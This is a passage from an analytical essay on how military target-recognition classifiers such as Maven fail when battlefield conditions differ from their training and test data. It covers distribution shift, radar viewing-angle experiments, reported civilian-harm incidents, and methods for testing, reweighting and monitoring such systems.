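If an analyst carefully checks every mark, the second classifier is probably better, because it finds 90 military objects instead of 60 and its false marks mostly just take up the analyst's time. If marks lead to strikes with little checking, the second classifier endangers four times as many civilian objects as the first.

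Ellis and colleagues recommend *cost-sensitive learning*, which gives different errors different weights in training, when some errors are more serious than others. Their example is a self-driving car, where stopping for a false alarm is much less serious than hitting a pedestrian. In targeting, however, a false alarm can kill a bystander.

Developers can also put the costs into the threshold. Let $c_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of missing a target, $c_{\text{false}}$ the cost of marking a civilian object, and $p$ a calibrated probability that the object is a target. Marking the object has the lower expected cost when $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$ exceeds $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$, which means

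$$p>\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}}+c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If marking a civilian object as a target is 99 times as bad as missing a target, the threshold should be 0.99. People may reasonably refuse to put a number on that comparison, but every threshold implies one. Setting the threshold at 0.8 means counting a false mark as four times as bad as a miss, and setting it at 0.5 means counting them as equally bad.

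Testers also need enough civilian objects of each kind to measure these errors separately. If a test set contains 40 independent images of ambulances and the classifier marks none of them as a target, the true error rate could still be as high as 7 per cent.

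## What happens when the battlefield differs from the data

A larger test set narrows the confidence interval around a score, but the interval still describes only the population that supplied the test images. If an army uses the classifier somewhere else, the error rate there can lie far outside it. Statisticians call a difference between the distribution of the data and that of the place of use a *distribution shift*. Whether anyone can correct for a shift depends on which part of the distribution has changed. The distribution splits in two ways:

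$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often each image occurs, $p(y\mid x)$ is how often each label is correct for a given image, $p(y)$ is how often each class occurs, and $p(x\mid y)$ is how often each image occurs within a class.

### Snow, delivery vans and captured tanks

Snow changes the distribution of images, $p(x)$, but a T-72 with snow on its hull is still a T-72, so $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. This is usually called *covariate shift*. A single rule could in principle be right in both summer and winter, but a classifier trained on summer images can still fail in winter because training didn't constrain its answers on snowy images.

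If the training set contains a little snow, developers can multiply each image's loss by a weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

If 1 per cent of the training images show snow but half of the field images will, giving each snowy image a weight of 50 and every other image a weight of about 0.5 makes the average loss match conditions in the field. In a set of 5,000 images, however, the 50 snowy ones then carry half the total weight, and a large network may memorise them. Weighting cannot help if the training set contains no snowy images.

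In *label shift*, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change while the images within each class stay the same. A detector developed on footage of a tank exercise might later watch a motorway with a thousand delivery vans for every tank. The logarithmic correction for class frequencies was made for this case, but it requires the share of targets in the new place, $\pi$. Developers can estimate that share without labels. If the system has a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, and marks a share $q$ of all objects in the field, then

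$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

If a system with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent marks 5.85 per cent of objects, then 1 per cent of the objects are targets. When targets are rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate can cause a large error in this estimate. If the false-alarm rate on the motorway is really 6 per cent, the system marks 6.84 per cent of objects, and the formula, which still uses 5 per cent, gives 2.2 per cent, more than double the true share.

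Capturing an enemy tank changes $p(y\mid x)$, which is *concept shift*. If the labels are "enemy" and "own", the correct label for a captured T-72 changes from "enemy" to "own". The pixels are the same as before, so someone inspecting field images cannot detect the shift without knowing whose tanks they show.

Real moves, such as Maven's to Ukraine, mix these shifts.

### Nets, added armour and decoys

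An enemy can deliberately make the battlefield differ from the training data. Nets and added armour change what tanks look like. When decoys are used, an image that would once have been correctly labelled "tank" may show a decoy instead. If an enemy sets out 50 perfect decoys among 100 tanks and the classifier labels all 150 as tanks, its precision is 67 per cent, and better training cannot raise that figure while decoys and tanks produce the same image. A second sensor that detects heat might tell them apart, because an inflatable tank has no warm engine, but the enemy can put a heater inside it.

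The larger difference from weather is that an enemy chooses. If $A$ is the set of changes the enemy can afford and $a(x)$ is the image after change $a$, the error rate to worry about is the worst one in the set:

$$\max_{a\in A}\;\Pr\big[f(a(x))\neq y\big]$$

Suppose crews can arrange a camouflage net over a tank in ten ways, and a detector finds 95 per cent of tanks with each of nine arrangements but only 20 per cent with the tenth. A test that uses all ten equally gives a detection rate of 87.5 per cent. Once crews settle on the tenth arrangement, the rate falls to 20 per cent.

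### A bound on the error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a move. It applies to problems with two classes and to every classifier $h$ in a family $H$, such as all the networks that one architecture can produce:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

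The error rate in the old setting, where the training data came from, is $\varepsilon_S(h)$, and the error rate in the new setting is $\varepsilon_T(h)$. The middle term measures how different the images are:

$$\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)=\max_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|$$

This is the largest change, between the two settings, in how often two classifiers from the family disagree. Measuring disagreement takes images but no labels. The last term is the lowest total error that any one classifier in the family could have across both settings:

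$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with that lowest total error. In the new setting, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there exceeds the rate in the old setting by at most the middle term. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

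The earlier two-cue classifier illustrates the terms. The shape rule was right on 90 per cent of training images and the background rule on all of them, so they disagreed on 10 per cent. In a place where background is unrelated to the label, they disagree on 50 per cent, so the middle term is the difference, 0.4. The shape rule has the lowest combined error across the two settings, 0.1 + 0.1, so $\lambda$ is 0.2. For the background rule, the bound is 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the true error in the new place is 0.5. For the shape rule, the bound is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7, although the true error is only 0.1.

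Calculating $\lambda$ required knowing that shape gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time in the new setting, which nobody can learn without labelled images from there. Suppose T-72s appear in 20 per cent of the images in both settings, but all are "enemy" in the first and, having been captured, "own" in the second. The images are identical, so the middle term is zero. Any fixed answer to a T-72 is wrong in one of the two settings, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.2. A classifier that was perfect in the first setting is wrong on a fifth of all images in the second, and no amount of unlabelled footage would reveal this. A developer with enough labelled images from the new setting can measure the error directly and does not need the bound.

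The middle term, the distance between the two sets of images, isn't much use for large networks either. Developers can estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and a large network can tell desert from snow almost perfectly. The term then comes close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100 per cent. A collapse is therefore consistent with the theory, but only field results and experiments can show how often collapses happen.

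### The Air Force missile test

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental recognition program that did poorly when its data changed. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well when one sensor supplied slanted views of a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

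The 90 per cent in the headline is the program's own confidence, not a measured success rate. Simpson's wording could mean either that the program's average confidence was 90 per cent or that it was highly confident about nine answers in ten. On the first reading, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 65 percentage points. On either reading, sending only low-confidence answers to an analyst would have missed most of the mistakes.

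The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show how much of the loss in performance came from the angle. This also makes it hard to accept the article's description of the change as a subtle tweak. The account is a spoken summary by one officer, Simpson, who gave no score for the original conditions, no number of images and no explanation of what counted as a correct answer. He blamed the training data and wanted the Air Force to carry on with the technology.

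### Maven in jungle and snow

The public figures on Maven's accuracy come mainly from Manson. *The AI that transformed American warfare*, a 14 May 2026 review of her book, reports that models with success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan achieved only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the rate in the Philippines was 30 per cent or lower, and that the objects were different as well as the background.

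Neither account dates the trials or defines success, and the definition matters. If "success rate" means precision, a drop from 70 to 30 per cent could happen without any loss of recognition. The ratio of right marks to wrong ones is

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{d}{f}$$

The ratio of correct detections to false alarms falls from 7:3 to 3:7 if targets become about 5.4 times rarer relative to other objects, even if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Manson's remark that the algorithms "couldn't recognize anything" in the Philippines suggests that recognition did fail, but the two percentages alone don't prove it.

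Detection fell at least as steeply in Ukraine in early 2022, where the algorithms had trouble with snow and damaged tanks. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. Maven's team went from more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *The AI that transformed American warfare*. Long after that, the system still produced ten false detections per square kilometre. Kraus reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 potential targets to Ukraine with Maven's help on its busiest day. Someone had to discard a great many false detections to produce that list, since an area of 30 square kilometres would contain 300 of them.

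*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the only published comparison with people: a success rate of about 60 per cent for Maven in tests and 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The summary is undated, but the Bloomberg feature behind it is apparently the one that OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) excerpted on 29 February 2024. Manson said in Hendrix that she visited the corps for a magazine article after she started covering Maven in about 2023. The comparison is therefore at least two years older than the models in use in 2026. Its size is unknown, and it includes no human score for jungle or snow. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team found it hard to judge its algorithms because it had no human baseline.

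At these two rates, the share of objects found depends heavily on how people and software divide the work. If analysts and Maven each searched the same images separately and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only 0.16 × 0.40, or 6.4 per cent, of the objects. If the analysts looked only where Maven had put a mark, they could find at most 60 per cent.

### Viewing angle under controlled conditions

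In field reports, the effect of viewing angle is mixed with the effects of everything else that changes in a war. Shaya could isolate it better because ATRNet-STAR contains radar images of the same 40 civilian vehicle types at four depression angles. He trained ConvNeXt networks on all 14 combinations of one, two or three angles and tested each network at the angles left out of its training. Every training run used 230 images per vehicle type, divided equally among its angles, so the number of images stayed the same however many angles were used.

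Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees, where guessing would give 2.5 per cent. The 30-degree figure is for networks trained at one angle; those trained at two angles averaged 36.8 per cent. The table shows results for networks trained at one angle.

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
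|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

Accuracy depends on more than the size of the gap. At a gap of 15 degrees, it ranges from 41.6 to 71.9 per cent, a spread larger than the difference between the averages for 15 and 30 degrees. Accuracy is lowest at the steep end, where Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that shadows, layover and the main reflecting points change fastest.

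Geometry supports this for layover but not for shadows. A vehicle of height $h$ seen at depression angle $\theta$ casts a shadow of length $h/\tan\theta$, and layover shifts the echo from its roof towards the radar by $h\tan\theta$. For a van two metres high, the shadow shrinks from 7.5 to 3.5 metres between 15 and 30 degrees, but only from 2.0 to 1.2 metres between 45 and 60. The layover shift grows from 0.5 to 1.2 metres over the first interval and from 2.0 to 3.5 metres over the second.

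With the number of images fixed, training on more angles did not improve accuracy at a given gap between training and test angles. At a 15-degree gap, networks averaged 57.9 per cent accuracy with one training angle, 57.5 with two and 56.3 with three. For tests at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0 per cent, and replacing half of those images with ones taken at 15 degrees lowered accuracy to 63.9.

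This finding has limits, because training on an extra angle usually narrows the gap between training and test angles for some views. A network trained only on images taken at 15 degrees scored 22.4 per cent at 60 degrees. When half of its training images were taken at 45 degrees instead, it scored 38.6 per cent. An army that knows its aircraft will look down at 45 degrees should collect images near that angle, while one that doesn't know should collect them at a range of angles. Shaya did not test larger training sets, with which extra angles might help more.

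The percentages probably don't apply to tanks. Networks trained at one angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on held-back chips from that angle, but they may have done so partly by recognising patches of ground. Part of the fall may therefore come from losing this shortcut. On MSTAR, Fu and colleagues' ordinary network scored far higher than these networks when the angle changed from 17 to 30 degrees, but it only had to choose among four vehicle types.

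### A library with gaps

Military radar systems compare images with a reference library, and an army's library may hold images of most vehicles at most angles but of a new enemy launcher at only one. Shaya imitated this by using training images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and of the remaining ten at one, then repeating the experiment until every type had been among the ten.

When no type had training images at 60 degrees, networks trained at 15 degrees scored 22.4 per cent there. When the 30 library types had images at 60 degrees, accuracy on the ten types without them dropped to 9.0 per cent. The networks labelled 89.5 per cent of those ten types' chips as library types, compared with 75 per cent for random guesses. The drop was smaller when the gap in angle was smaller, from 41.0 to 28.7 per cent at 30 degrees and from 71.0 to 68.6 per cent at 15 degrees.

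Shaya's explanation is that an image's apparent angle becomes a clue to its class. Every training image taken at 60 degrees showed one of the 30 library types, so a network could lower its loss by giving the other ten types low scores whenever an image looked steeply angled. The correction for class frequencies can't fix this because it uses the logarithm of each type's training frequency. At that angle, the frequency is zero for the ten missing types, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

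The design may exaggerate the effect. To keep totals equal, each missing type supplied 230 chips at the first angle and each library type 115, so a chip's resemblance to first-angle images also became a clue in favour of the missing types. Shaya calls the wrong identifications confident but reports only the names the networks gave, not their scores.

An operator would have little warning, since the same networks got 68.6 per cent of the library types right at 60 degrees and would seem fairly competent there. As a simple precaution, Shaya proposes that software compare the radar's angle, which is always known, with the library entries for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

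### An out-of-date record in Minab

A classifier that fails in snow mislabels a current image. A different failure occurs when people rely on an outdated record. On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts of the dead differ.

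The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance. The US targeting database still listed the site as military. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a software tool that wasn't linked to that database. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but no one corrected the entry. The same article cites a New York Times report that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery.

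*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the target-development platform carried alerts to recheck old information and that commanders set them aside to move quickly. Analysts had updated records for mobile and more threatening sites first, leaving fixed sites such as the school until last. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that compressed planning, cuts in civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI also contributed. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

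Some staff at US Central Command seem to have relied too heavily on Maven to check records. They expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

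None of these accounts describes an image classifier mistaking the school for something else, so there is no evidence that a classifier's training data played a part. Vals AI's later test of general models on images of the site is not evidence about the cause either. The Pentagon has not released its report, and nearly everything known about the report comes from anonymous officials.

The distinction affects the remedy, because retraining a network does not correct a database. Comparing a good classifier's output on recent images with the records might expose some mistakes. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hope for automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. But commanders reportedly set aside the alerts they already had, and more alerts will do little good if that happens again.

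### Human failures and quick retraining

Defenders of these systems point out that people make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions too. Trained analysts scored 84 per cent, so they got about one object in six wrong. Kraus recalls the American drone strike, carried out without Maven, that killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. *The AI that transformed American warfare* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a strike. On the same video, Maven detected him in less than a second.

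These cases are good reasons to use software to check analysts' work, but they don't show that people lose as much accuracy as networks do when the setting changes. No published test has measured analysts' accuracy before and after a move from desert to jungle. People probably lose less, since someone who has seen people only against sand can still recognise a person against leaves, but this is a guess.

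Suppose three analysts judge an image independently and each is right 84 per cent of the time. Their majority verdict will be right about 93 per cent of the time. Three copies of one network always give the same answer to the same image, so a majority vote among them is no more accurate than a single copy. Real analysts aren't fully independent either, as the repeated reviews of the Minab building show.

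The reply about retraining has better evidence, starting with the overnight retraining for Ukraine that Manson described in Bateman and Manson. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *The AI that transformed American warfare*. At a minute per image, 20 annotators could label them in a little over eight hours, so labelling can be quick if the images exist and the annotators can recognise the objects. Kraus writes that by May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing potential targets to Ukraine. Maven had clearly become useful, though better algorithms weren't the only reason.

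Although three months is fast for military procurement, it is slow for a campaign that hits 1,000 targets on its first day. Manson told The Wire China that it is "mission-critical" to have algorithms suited to the terrain and the enemy's weapons in the opening days.

Someone also has to notice the failure before retraining can begin, and the Air Force program's confidence would not have revealed it. Retraining also doesn't help with tanks that nets hide from annotators, because those tanks don't get labeled.

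## How to test for conditions that the data do not cover

Several kinds of test can reveal some failures like those in the Philippines and Ukraine before an army deploys a classifier. Each test relies on an assumption about how the place of use will differ from the places covered by the existing data.

### Listing and counting the conditions

Testers can begin by writing down the factors that change an image and the values each factor can take. Suppose they list 10 vehicles, 4 viewing angles, 4 kinds of terrain, 3 kinds of weather and 3 levels of concealment. The number of combinations is

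$$10\times4\times4\times3\times3=1{,}440$$

At 30 images per combination, a full test needs 43,200 images, more than 13 times as many as the MSTAR test set contains. Even if a classifier made no errors on 30 independent images of a combination, its true error rate for that combination could still be about 10 per cent. Staging the combinations is harder than reaching the required number of images, because testers have to take each vehicle to each terrain and wait for the right weather.

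A smaller plan covers every pair of values at least once. One test of a T-72 seen at 30 degrees, in forest, in snow and under a net covers ten pairs. Each test can cover only one of the 40 pairs of vehicle and angle, so the plan needs at least 40 tests, or 1,200 images at 30 images per test.

With fewer tests, the plan can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. Suppose a detector works with any two of snow, forest and netting, but fails when all three occur together, because a snow-covered net among trees looks like a bush. The plan covers each pair, but may do so in three separate tests, none of which includes all three conditions. For vehicle, angle and terrain there are 160 possible triples, and 40 tests can cover at most a quarter of them, so a failure limited to one vehicle at one angle on one terrain would probably go unnoticed.

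Neither plan covers factors that nobody wrote down. Testers who drew up their list before the war in Ukraine would probably have left out metal cages welded over turrets.

The list is still useful because it sets the limits of what the developer can claim. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) tells safety engineers to define the operating environment first and to make every safety claim about that environment. In one example, the developers of software that looks for cancer in X-ray images must define which imaging devices may supply the images, because performance can vary between devices. A claim about a tank detector might likewise be limited to uncovered tanks on open ground, photographed in daylight at angles of 30 to 45 degrees with one named camera.

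*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written partly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, defines assurance as applying only while a system operates "within its defined scope". Someone then has to notice when the system leaves that scope. This is easy when the viewing angle changes, because the aircraft records it, but much harder when targets are concealed, because an operator has no way of knowing that a tank the detector missed was under a net.

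### Holding out whole scenes

Random held-out images cannot show how a classifier will perform in new conditions, because they come from the same scenes as the training images. Testers can instead train on desert and forest, test on snow, and then repeat the test with each of the other scenes left out in turn. The ATRNet-STAR test in which one network's score fell from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent worked this way, but with only one division of the scenes. Testers can leave out flights, sensors or individual vehicles in the same way. Background-only tests are also useful, because they show whether a classifier could identify targets from the scenery alone.

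How much a held-out test reveals about the next place depends mainly on the number of places. Suppose testers hold out $n$ places, and the next place is no more unusual than they are. It is then equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$, so the chance that the classifier does worse there than in every place tested is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With five scenes, as in ATRNet-STAR, that chance is one in six. Testers need 19 places to bring it down to 5 per cent. More images of the same five scenes would make each scene's score more precise but would not change the one-in-six chance. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the next place because the classifier does badly there, but an enemy would try to choose such a place.

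A held-out test result applies only to the network tested, and retraining can produce a network with very different accuracy. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, trained 50 copies of a small network on SAMPLE's simulated radar images of ten vehicles, changing only the random starting values. The copies' accuracy ranged from 69.9 to 86.5 per cent on measured images taken at 13.5 to 17.5 degrees, close to the training angles, and from 10.5 to 95.6 per cent on measured images taken at about 30 degrees.

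The 30-degree set has only 114 images and two types of vehicle, so the exact range would probably change with a larger set, but chance in the choice of images cannot explain a range of 85 points. An army that retrains a classifier overnight, as Maven's suppliers did for Ukraine, has to repeat the held-out tests on the new version.

### Reweighting results by expected conditions

An overall test score depends on how many images the testers happened to take in each condition. If they know the accuracy $a_c$ in each condition $c$ and can estimate the share $w_c$ of field images that will show it, they can calculate the accuracy to expect:

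$$A_{\text{use}}=\sum_c w_c\,a_c$$

A hypothetical classifier is 90 per cent accurate in desert, 60 per cent in forest and 30 per cent in snow.

| Condition | Accuracy | Share of test images | Share of field images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Forest | 60% | 15% | 40% |
| Snow | 30% | 5% | 50% |
| Weighted accuracy | | 82.5% | 48% |

The network and its accuracy in each condition are the same in both columns. A buyer who saw only the 82.5 per cent would badly overestimate its accuracy in a winter campaign, but a buyer who had the three separate figures could calculate the 48 per cent. Developers should therefore publish the separate figures, so that a unit can weight them by the mix of conditions it expects and change the weights with the season.

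Reweighting also gives more weight to the conditions with the fewest images. If the test had 1,000 images, only 50 showed snow, and 15 correct answers out of 50 give a confidence interval of about 19 to 44 per cent. Because snow now makes up half of the weighted average, this uncertainty alone means field accuracy could be from about 43 to 55 per cent. It would have been better to spend the same budget on equal numbers of images in each condition.

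The calculation treats all snow as the same condition. If the test images show fresh snow on a Norwegian road but the classifier is used where half-melted snow lies on ploughed earth, the 30 per cent figure may be wrong, and changing the weight given to snow will not correct it.

Testers have no accuracy figure to include in the sum for a condition they haven't tested, so they can only give limits on field accuracy. Suppose a fifth of the field images will show vehicles in smoke, which the test lacked, and the rest will have the mix above. Field accuracy is then 38.4 per cent if the classifier gets every smoky image wrong and 58.4 per cent if it gets every one right. To narrow that range, testers need to photograph vehicles in smoke and test the classifier on the images.

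### Detecting unfamiliar images

Testers cannot cover every condition, so some developers add a second program that checks each image and warns when it differs too much from the training data. Researchers call this check out-of-distribution detection. After a warning, the system can *abstain*, which means it gives no answer and passes the image to a person.

Rainey and colleagues tested a method that measures distances inside the network. Just before its final scores, their network reduces each image to 256 numbers. Call this list $\varphi(x)$. The method scales the list to length one and finds the distance to the nearest list $z_i$ from a reference set of familiar images:

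$$z=\frac{\varphi(x)}{\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert},\qquad d(x)=\min_i\lVert z-z_i\rVert$$

The researchers set the limit so that 99 per cent of the reference images fall within it. The program flags any new image whose distance exceeds the limit.

Like the training images, the reference images were simulated radar images with a lot of random noise. The noise was necessary because networks trained without it got 11 to 26 per cent of the measured validation images right, compared with 73 to 92 per cent for networks trained with it. Rainey and colleagues then examined four of the 50 copies closely.

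| Test images | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no added noise: flagged | 66.2% | 92.0% | 48.3% | 90.6% |
| Simulated, no added noise: correct | 98.4% | 91.0% | 99.1% | 93.5% |
| Measured, 13.5° to 17.5°: flagged | 30.2% | 30.3% | 15.8% | 32.1% |
| Measured, 13.5° to 17.5°: correct | 69.0% | 79.9% | 81.1% | 87.2% |
| Measured, about 30°: flagged | 87.7% | 88.6% | 81.6% | 95.6% |
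| Measured, about 30°: correct | 26.3% | 67.5% | 44.7% | 80.7% |

The check gave far more warnings for the simulated images without noise than for the measured images at similar angles, although the networks classified the simulated images more accurately. At 30 degrees, the warnings were justified for network A, which classified only a quarter of the images correctly. The check gave even more warnings for network D, which classified four out of five correctly. Across all 50 copies, the share of 30-degree images that passed the check had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation was statistically significant only for the measured images at the lower angles, where it was weak (0.36).

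Rainey and colleagues conclude that the check cannot replace measuring accuracy. This makes sense, because the distance shows how unusual an image is for the network, and an unusual image may still contain everything needed to classify it correctly. They tried one type of network and one main method, so a better detector may exist. They mention reaching a similar conclusion with a second method, but they had not yet published that work.

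The check flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of pure noise, none of which had anything to do with the task. It would therefore be useful for catching a broken sensor or a video feed connected to the wrong program. The experiment did not include a harder and more important case, a radar image of a vehicle that is missing from the class list, such as a tractor.

How much abstention helps depends on which answers the system withholds. On the measured images at the lower angles, network D gave 172 wrong answers out of 1,345. If the system withheld its answers on all 432 flagged images, it would avoid 96 of those errors but also lose 336 correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining images would rise from 87.2 to 91.7 per cent. An analyst would have to look at about a third of the images, and 76 errors would remain.

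At 30 degrees, the same rule would send almost every image to the analyst. That might be right for network A, but with network D the analyst would receive most of the images that the network could have classified correctly. A developer can tell the two networks apart only with labelled images from 30 degrees, and could use those images to measure accuracy directly.

### Field trials

In a field trial, testers fly the real sensor over real vehicles whose positions they have recorded. A trial includes conditions that a collection of photographs usually lacks, such as vibration, transmission faults and the need for an operator to react while the aircraft moves on.

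According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the US Army's C5ISR Center, a laboratory for sensors and communications, tested its aided target recognition software with an operational unit in 2026 and used the soldiers' comments to adapt it to drone missions. The centre is combining the software with another Army centre's drone-teaming program to see how recognition works across a group of aircraft, before a live flight test the Army plans at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The Army trains the models on images from a range of environments and wants them to spot hidden and camouflaged targets in poor conditions.

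ExecutiveGov's report contains no detection rates or false-alarm rates, so readers can't judge from it whether the software does this. Soldiers' comments can reveal that a display is confusing or that marks appear too late, but they are a poor way to measure missed targets, because a soldier who relies on the display doesn't see what it leaves out. The location matters too, because Yuma is in a desert. In the invented example above, a successful flight there would confirm the 90 per cent but provide no evidence about the 30 per cent.

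Trials can also imitate an opponent who adapts to the detector, which no fixed set of images can do. In the earlier camouflage example, only one of ten netting arrangements defeated the detector. If testers pick three of the ten at random, they have a 30 per cent chance of including that one. If they let tank crews watch the detector's output and reward them for avoiding detection, the crews will probably find that arrangement within days. But the crews can use only the nets and branches available at the test site, and a real enemy may have better ones.

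### Monitoring after fielding

No trial lasts as long as a war, so testing has to continue once the system is in use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* makes any declaration of assurance conditional on testers checking the system again at intervals and after events that might change its performance.

A small number of checks can reveal a large drop in accuracy. Suppose a classifier was 90 per cent accurate in tests, and an officer establishes the true answer for 20 of its identifications, picked at random. The officer raises the alarm if five or more are wrong. If accuracy is still 90 per cent, the officer will raise a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time. If accuracy has fallen to 60 per cent, the officer will detect the drop about 95 per cent of the time.

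Establishing the 20 true answers is the hard part. Video of a strike shows an explosion, but often not what was there before it. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* relays a New York Times investigation, which found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that the drone then used AI to select a specific target. Investigators identified an Nvidia computer in the wreckage and software that appeared to work by visual recognition. They believe that the drone selected the propane tanks, but even with the hardware, they had to infer this. If they knew that it had aimed at the tanks, they still would not know whether the network had recognised them as propane tanks or mistaken them for something else.

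Establishing the truth after each use is harder when a classifier is used often. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days during the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. An image classifier did not choose all of those targets, but the rate shows how much work a staff would face if it had to establish the truth after every use.

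Missed targets are even harder to monitor, because nobody investigates a place where the system found nothing. Staff who check only the objects the system marked will learn a good deal about false alarms but almost nothing about misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, including 100 targets, the system left 9,415 objects unmarked, and 10 of those were targets. An analyst who carefully examined 1,000 of the unmarked objects would find about one missed target.

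### Failures that testers can foresee only as a class

Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, argues that some failures will escape all of these methods. He says that an autonomous system in use needs complete, relevant and accurate data that match the data from its development and testing. War is dynamic and adversarial, so the system will often not get such data, and its performance will sometimes differ from its test results. He concludes that these systems will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

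Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers who act on that rating might not know it was wrong or have time to check it. The article also describes a real case from October 2020, when an executive of a military sensor company presented an algorithm in a video that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. The algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. A failure that shows up before use does limited harm, because soldiers know to look out for it. The article contrasts this with an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several radiators for people, an error that soldiers might discover only after the shooting.

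The first half of the conclusion is sound. If a serious failure occurs once in 10,000 uses and an army uses the system 30,000 times, the chance of at least one failure is about 95 per cent. The second half is too strong if it means that nobody could have foreseen each failure. Most of the documented failures were easy to foresee. Any sensible list of conditions includes jungle and snow, and anyone planning for a tank war can predict destroyed tanks. Maven failed on these because nobody had collected the images, for reasons of time, access and priorities.

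The argument does hold for the whole set of possible failures. Five more factors with three values each would raise the 1,440 combinations to 349,920. A tester could think of any one of those, radiators included, but could not test them all or know which would matter. Rainey and colleagues' results support this. Networks B and C had nearly the same accuracy on measured images at the lower angles, but at 30 degrees one got 67.5 per cent right and the other 44.7 per cent. A tester could have predicted that a new angle would reduce accuracy, but could not have told from the lower-angle scores which network would lose more.

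Rifles, aircraft and soldiers also fail in ways that nobody expected, so unforeseen failures alone are not a reason to ban a system. But aircraft designers have an advantage over the makers of classifiers. Air behaves the same way in every country, and investigators usually recover enough of a crashed aircraft to find the cause. A classifier's images change with the place and the opponent, and the cause of its errors may leave no trace.

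Holland Michel also asks how anyone can be held responsible for a failure that no existing test could have revealed. The defined scope may provide part of the answer. Even if a commander cannot foresee that a detector will confuse radiators with people, the commander can know that nobody has tested it in a city in winter and can be held responsible for deciding to use it there.

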